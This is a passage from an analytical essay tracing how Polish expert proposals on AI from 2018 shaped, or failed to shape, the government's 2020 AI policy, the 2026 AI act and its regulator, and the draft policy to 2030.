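Szostek thought that legal personality for AI systems would contradict the classical principles of civil law and would not help establish liability. This is convincing, because a victim who could sue only the AI system would get nothing unless someone had given it money or insurance. He also saw an attempt to shift responsibility for autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles onto consumers. The main text proposes no rule for accidents involving such vehicles, only further analysis.

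The experts suggested that Polish copyright law should state explicitly that only a human can be an author. They accepted that investors in AI might later need a separate right to protect their spending, but thought such a right premature in 2018 and wanted a social and economic assessment first.

Damian Flisak of the Coalition for Polish Innovation argued against ownership of machine data. He used the example of a car that records a fallen tree blocking part of the road. An ownership right could cover either the digital record or the information that the tree is there, and he thought a monopoly on information would be hard to justify. Users would also have to keep checking who owned which data, which he expected to paralyse the market. He preferred access rules adapted to each industry.

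AI developers often use personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for, and some of it comes from sensors whose owners did not knowingly supply it. Xawery Konarski, a technology lawyer, therefore wanted the data protection authority to explain how developers should inform people, obtain consent for new purposes and assess risks. He also asked it to list the anonymisation techniques it considered effective, which would give developers some certainty.

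Aleksandra Auleytner considered fitting AI with a "black box" that would record every operation, so that its decisions could be explained. The European Parliament had already proposed one for advanced robots that would record the logical steps behind each decision. For a neural network, the record might consist of millions of multiplications. An investigator could use it to reconstruct what had happened, but a rejected job applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Auleytner cited a warning from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, that even developers increasingly could not understand their systems.

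Monika Namysłowska of the University of Łódź found a more specific gap in consumer law. Courts can strike out unfair contract terms, but they generally cannot review the price if the seller has stated it clearly. A seller could therefore use an algorithm to work out that a customer urgently needs something and charge more for it, without breaking the rules on unfair terms, as long as the higher price was clearly displayed. Monika Jagielska of the University of Silesia added that small businesses are at the same disadvantage as consumers against companies with huge amounts of data, and she thought the existing definition of a consumer no longer made sense.

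To support people who lose their jobs to AI, the legal experts also suggested considering a tax on robots' work, a charge on employers who use AI to cut jobs, or a fund those employers would have to pay into. The money would go mainly to training or a minimum income. It would have helped workers whom Group 3's tax relief largely missed, but the charges would have discouraged the adoption of AI that Group 2 wanted to encourage.

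### What EU and Polish law now require

EU law has met the group's demand for disclosure more directly than its other demands. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has made it illegal to hide from people that they are talking to a machine, as Kaźmierczak explained in *AI Act od sierpnia* (2026). The Act also sets rules on bias in training data and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Unlike ETAI, it applies whether or not a project receives public money. The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, which is close to the short-term change the legal experts wanted.

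Most of Poland's own act on AI systems came into force on 11 August 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026). The act created a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the market. In September the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, appointed Pamela Krzypkowska as its chair. She planned to start by inspecting systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people, Rzeczpospolita reported in *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). The first complaints were arriving by the end of the month. In an interview with Rzeczpospolita, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), Krzypkowska said that people stand behind AI's black boxes and that nobody should shift responsibility onto the technology, which is much the same reason the lawyers had for rejecting legal personality for AI in 2018.

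The new regulator, the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji, combines some of the roles that Group 4 wanted to give its analysis centre. Its website offers both individual opinions and a complaints service, so a company could receive advice from the same body that later investigates it. Non-governmental organisations questioned Krzypkowska about the regulator's independence at a Senate hearing. They had some reason to, because the Ministry drafted the act and provides the commission's administrative support, and Krzypkowska had previously run the Ministry's research and innovation department, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). But the Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, which should give her more independence than Group 4's centre would have had from its member companies.

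## What the 2020 policy kept, changed and left out

The government took just over two years to turn the Assumptions into its own policy. The policy kept many of the experts' reasons for supporting AI, but dropped nearly all the numerical targets and replaced most of the proposed institutions with looser arrangements.

### From the experts to the resolution

On 26 February 2019 the ministers for digital affairs, entrepreneurship, science and investment signed a memorandum that created a joint drafting team. This brought in the Ministry of Science, which had nobody on the 2018 list of experts. The team put its draft policy for 2019–2027 out for public consultation in August. Six of its twelve members were officials whom the Ministry of Digital Affairs had assigned to the working groups in 2018, so they knew the experts' proposals well.

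Ciesielski, Flakiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Polityka Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji w Polsce na lata 2019*, thanked the working groups and borrowed heavily from Group 2. They reprinted several of its charts and warned that Poland could become a supplier of raw data, but left out the reference to Venezuela. They also copied Huś's misleading comparison of the 9.5 billion złoty with a single year's GDP.

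The government's committee for digital affairs approved a revised text in September 2020, and the Council of Ministers adopted it on 28 December. The official gazette, Monitor Polski, published the decision as *Uchwała nr 196 Rady Ministrów* (2021) on 12 January 2021, and it took effect the next day.

The final text barely mentions the experts. The Council of Ministers did not repeat the thanks given in 2019 and did not list the Assumptions among the documents it had taken into account. The list does include the European Commission's coordinated plan on AI, two sets of recommendations from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and the recommendations of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The policy cites Group 2 only as the source of a chart of AI's possible benefits to GDP.

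Officials also left an outdated objective in the policy, which was to promote Poland at the United Nations' 2020 Internet Governance Forum in Katowice. That meeting had already taken place online in November, and Katowice hosted the 2021 forum instead.

### Six areas and three time horizons

The 2020 policy covers society, innovative companies, science, education, international cooperation and the public sector. Each area has short-term objectives for 2023, medium-term objectives for 2027 and long-term goals after that. The long-term goals have no "tools" listed, but most of the other objectives do. For example, one tool for increasing demand for AI by 2023 was to require AI in the specifications of large public investments, such as gas pipelines and the restoration of bus services.

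Domestic demand was a weak point of Group 2's report, so putting it first was sensible. But a rule that every pipeline project must include some AI could easily lead contractors to add systems nobody needs.

The 2020 policy has no separate area for ethics and law. The 2019 draft covered them in separate annexes totalling about twenty pages. In the 2020 policy, the ethical measures are mostly under society and the public sector, and most of the legal positions take up a few lines of a table at the end.

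### The proposals compared

The table compares the main 2018 proposals with the policy that the Council of Ministers adopted. It also shows which items Ciesielski and colleagues had already kept or changed in 2019.

| 2018 proposal | Result | What the 2020 policy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20–25% of countries that build AI | Kept, but later | A goal for after 2027: "among the top 25% of economies producing innovative AI-based solutions" |
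| About 720 AI-building firms by 2025 | Left out | More AI companies by 2027, with no number; the 2019 draft still had "over 700" by 2025 |
| 9.5 billion złoty of investment by 2023 | Left out | A list of existing public programmes; the 2019 draft still had the target |
| 200,000 AI specialists by 2025 | Left out | No total; the 2019 draft reprinted Group 2's chart of required staff |
| AI Research Centre | Changed | A Virtual Research Institute, already in the 2019 draft |
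| National AI Innovation Fund | Left out | Existing venture capital funds, and loans with a state guarantee |
| Government AI Development Centre | Changed | An AI Policy Task Force and an AI Legislative Team |
| National Data Integration Node | Changed | "Virtual data repositories" and data trusts, both already in the 2019 draft |
| AI Technology Platform | Changed | Access to data centres with graphics processors by 2027; the 2019 draft had a computing service |
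| Central repository of medical records | Changed | "Pilot programmes for storing anonymised medical data" by 2023 |
| EDUBOX and the Polish Education Fund | Left out | Grants, loans or "tax amortisation" to help people change careers, by 2023 |
| ETAI | Left out | A compulsory self-assessment by public bodies that use algorithms, by 2023 |
| Ethics commission | Changed | The Legislative Team, and a "dynamic code of ethics" by 2027 |
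| AI analysis centre | Changed | Two observatories and an occasional AI Council |
| Duty of AI to disclose that it is AI | Left out | Only general principles of transparency |
| Limits on automated decisions | Changed | Explanations and the possibility of appeal, by 2023 |

Of these sixteen proposals, the 2020 policy kept only the vaguest in roughly its original form. It kept or extended several smaller ideas. Group 3 wanted regular forecasts of which occupations would grow or shrink, and the government promised them by 2023. It also went further than Group 3 on programming, planning to introduce professional machine learning software such as PyTorch in primary and secondary schools.

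### Goals without numbers

Group 2 had tied its goal of placing Poland among the leading countries to revenue, firms, investment and staff. The Council of Ministers kept the goal but did not specify a ranking, a measure of AI production or a deadline, so its success can't be checked. Two of the other long-term goals are easier to check: at least one globally recognised Polish AI company, and a place in the top ten of the AI Readiness Index published by the consultancy Oxford Insights.

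Officials did not explain why they dropped the figures, but they had good reason to doubt at least the figure of 200,000 specialists by 2025. Ciesielski and colleagues found only about 1,200 bachelor's and master's theses on practical uses of AI from the previous decade, including 198 from 2017. Their data covered 55% of all theses, so the true total for 2017 was perhaps 360. Many specialists never write a thesis on AI, but no reasonable allowance for them would bring the number trained at Polish universities close to 200,000.

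The investment target has a stranger history. The Council of Ministers listed twenty public programmes that could support AI, and their budgets add up to about 9.2 billion złoty, almost the sum that Group 2 had asked for. The resemblance is misleading. An energy programme and the venture funds of the Polish Development Fund, a state investment company, account for about 2.5 billion each, and both were open to projects that had nothing to do with AI. Only three of the programmes were mainly for AI:

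- INFOSTRATEG, an NCBR programme for machine learning research, with 840 million złoty
- the Innovative Applications of Digital Technologies Academy, which trained students in AI and cybersecurity, with 81 million
- doctorates on applied AI for people working in companies, with 47 million.

Together they had 968 million złoty, about a tenth of the total. Group 2 had also expected most of its 9.5 billion to come from private investors.

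In 2019 the drafting team still agreed with Huś that Polish innovation funding rewarded companies for meeting formal criteria. The final policy omits this criticism and offers AI companies many programmes that work this way. Huś had also wanted a state fund that would invest directly in companies. The government relied partly on funds that invest through other funds, and proposed guaranteed loans, although Huś had ruled out bank credit for young firms. The loan proposal was closer to the technology credit that Group 1 preferred.

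The 2020 policy kept far more of Group 2's benefit estimates than of its targets. The Council of Ministers added together the figures for the group's five priority sectors and its four others, called all nine priorities and gave the total as 2.65% of GDP. A list that includes farming, cybersecurity and marketing is too broad to give a ministry much help in deciding what to fund. The government also kept the Gartner jobs forecast, rounding it up to 130 new jobs for every 100 existing ones, which is no more informative about Poland than the original figure.

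### Institutions and data

Group 2 had wanted one strong leader for each part of the AI economy, but the government planned six bodies, with the AI Policy Task Force in charge. The prime minister's plenipotentiary for GovTech Polska, a programme that helps public bodies buy new technology, would chair the task force. The other five bodies were a contact point for EU funding, a labour market observatory, an international policy observatory, the AI Council and the Legislative Team.

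This arrangement avoids the conflicts of interest in Group 4's analysis centre, but partly by leaving out the certificates and complaints. Non-governmental organisations still had a place on the AI Council. According to the Polish original, Rada Ministrów's *Polityka dla rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce od roku 2020* (2020), the council would also have a balance between sectors. The official English translation omits this.

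The Council of Ministers chose a less centralised approach to data than Group 2's single Node. It preferred data trusts, in which several organisations share data under agreed rules, together with the existing portal for public data. It kept the principle of exchange by promising incentives for companies with large amounts of data to give each other access, but dropped the three levels of access, the most carefully designed part of the Node.

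On medical data, the government mentioned patients' explicit consent, which Szewczyk had not discussed. The English sentence is clumsy, and it is hard to tell whether anonymised records would need consent too. The translation is not reliable enough to settle this, because it also lists North Korea, presumably instead of South Korea, among the countries with which Poland wanted permanent cooperation on AI.

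### Ethics without outside assessors

The self-assessment that replaced ETAI is a much weaker check. Under the 2020 policy, a labour office that wanted an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories would have to identify possible errors and biases in advance, say who is responsible for the system and describe its precautions. But the office would be judging its own project before anyone had used the system on real people, whereas Group 4 wanted outside experts to assess it and check it again later.

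ETAI would also have covered different organisations from the self-assessment. It would have applied to a company building a cancer detector with an NCBR grant, while the self-assessment applies to public administration. This closes a gap in Group 4's plan, since an office that buys a finished system with its ordinary budget would have to assess it, but the company with the grant would not have to assess anything. Group 4 had hoped to use public grants and purchases to make companies think about harm, whereas under the 2020 policy ministers were to make sure that this money rewarded the use of AI.

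The 2020 policy gave somewhat more protection to people affected by decisions. The government promised a model explanation for decisions made "with the help of" AI and a way to appeal them, particularly where they affect someone's rights. This wording would still protect people when a clerk signs the decision, which improves on Group 4's reference to "binding" decisions, a term it left undefined. The policy still names no decision that the state must leave to a person. It rightly dropped the proposal for "preventive censorship" on social networks.

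The 2020 policy kept, almost unchanged, the Group 4 lawyers' opposition to legal personality for AI and to ownership of industrial data. The lawyers had wanted to study liability before deciding on it, but the Council of Ministers decided that developers would be liable if they had not taken proper care, and that operators would be liable for the risk even without fault. If a hospital's cancer detector missed a tumour, the hospital would have to pay, while the company that designed it could avoid liability by showing that it had been careful. This is hard on hospitals, which usually cannot inspect the software. By contrast, the EU's 2024 product liability directive made software producers liable for defects without proof of fault.

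### What came from the experts and what came from abroad

In the European declaration of April 2018, Poland had already agreed to work on public data, education and labour markets, so a Polish policy would have covered these subjects even without the experts' advice. A match between the two texts therefore does not prove that the experts caused it.

The experts' influence on the 2020 policy is clearest in its unusual details. The figure of 2.65% of GDP would not have come from any EU or OECD text, and the top 25% goal is plainly Group 2's. The government also wanted research on processing Polish, in cooperation with other Slavic-speaking countries. Borowiecki and Zieliński had recommended almost the same thing in Group 2's research map.

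The source of the policy's position on legal personality for AI is harder to trace. Szostek opposed granting it in 2018, but the EU's expert group did too in 2019, and officials cited that group's recommendations. The officials may well have reached the same view without either.

Most of the ethical framework came from abroad. The Council of Ministers adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system and the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as human oversight and technical robustness. The policy no longer uses Group 4's four values as headings, but dignity still appears throughout. The planned code of ethics would draw on the article of the Polish constitution that protects dignity. The self-assessment probably came from abroad too, since the policy refers to ALTAI, a checklist by the EU's expert group for organisations to assess their own AI systems.

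### From paper to delivery

The Council of Ministers left many details for later. It expected each minister to submit a yearly plan with actions, costs and funding sources, and it asked the Task Force to develop measures of progress. The Task Force would also propose the members, powers and funding of the other five bodies, so none of them had a budget at the start.

The resolution in Monitor Polski required the minister responsible for computerisation to report to the Council of Ministers by 1 September each year, beginning in 2021, but did not require the reports to be published. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki had abolished the separate Ministry of Digital Affairs in October 2020 and taken over its responsibilities, so in the first years he had to report to a council that he chaired, which weakened supervision further.

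The AI programmes with definite budgets are also poor evidence of what the policy achieved, since they were already on the government's list when ministers voted. INFOSTRATEG was already connected with the work of 2018. The Ministry had promised NCBR competitions for applied AI in its 2018–2019 action plan, Group 1 had asked for an NCBR programme on the data economy, and INFOSTRATEG was in the 2019 draft. With a budget of 840 million złoty, it is probably the largest practical result of that period, although NCBR might have created something similar without the experts.

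In 2021 NCBR also founded IDEAS NCBR, a company that carried out AI research and tried to connect scientists with business. The 2020 policy had not called for it, but it was much closer to Group 2's Research Centre than a virtual institute could be.

Coordination, which Group 2 had considered essential, remained a problem. In a draft of the next policy, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji (2025) wrote that many institutions were still funding AI projects in parallel, with NCBR, NCN and PARP among the most important. Huś had identified much the same problem seven years earlier.

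### The policy to 2030

In 2025 the Ministry, which the government had restored in 2023, opened a consultation on a draft policy for the years to 2030. In the foreword to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku*, deputy minister Dariusz Standerski promised to consider every comment and wrote that the whole AI "ecosystem" should help write the policy and carry it out. Group 2 had also used "ecosystem" for its six parts of the AI economy, but by 2025 the word was too common to show any direct influence.

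The new policy would replace the 2020 policy, whose first deadline was 2023. According to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026), an official impact assessment, the old policy no longer suited the technology, the regulations or the market. The Ministry was still revising the draft in spring 2026, and organisations were submitting comments in May.

Officials again set a national ambition, now for Poland to be among the leaders of the "AI Continent", the European Commission's name for its plan to develop AI in Europe. They also connected the policy with more of the government's other work. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji (2026) listed INFOSTRATEG, programmes for digital health and schools, and a separate defence ministry strategy for AI to 2039, whereas the 2020 policy had excluded national defence.

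Targets had been a problem in 2018, when Group 2 set measurable ones that were often unrealistic, and they were a problem again in the new draft. In June 2025 the Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications (PIIT), an industry body, sent the Ministry seventeen pages of comments, *Uwagi do Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji do 2030 roku* (2025). PIIT complained that the draft did not have enough mechanisms for carrying it out and did not turn the main parts of the European plan into measurable indicators.

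In May 2026 the non-governmental transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska (2026) renewed Group 4's demand for disclosure. It asked the Ministry to add a public register of the AI systems used in public administration and a duty to label any official action that involves AI. It called these minimum guarantees and wanted measurable indicators for both. An unemployed person would learn from the label that an algorithm had helped to choose their category. Journalists and researchers could use the register to find such a system without first making a freedom of information request, as Panoptykon had to do for the labour offices' scoring rules.
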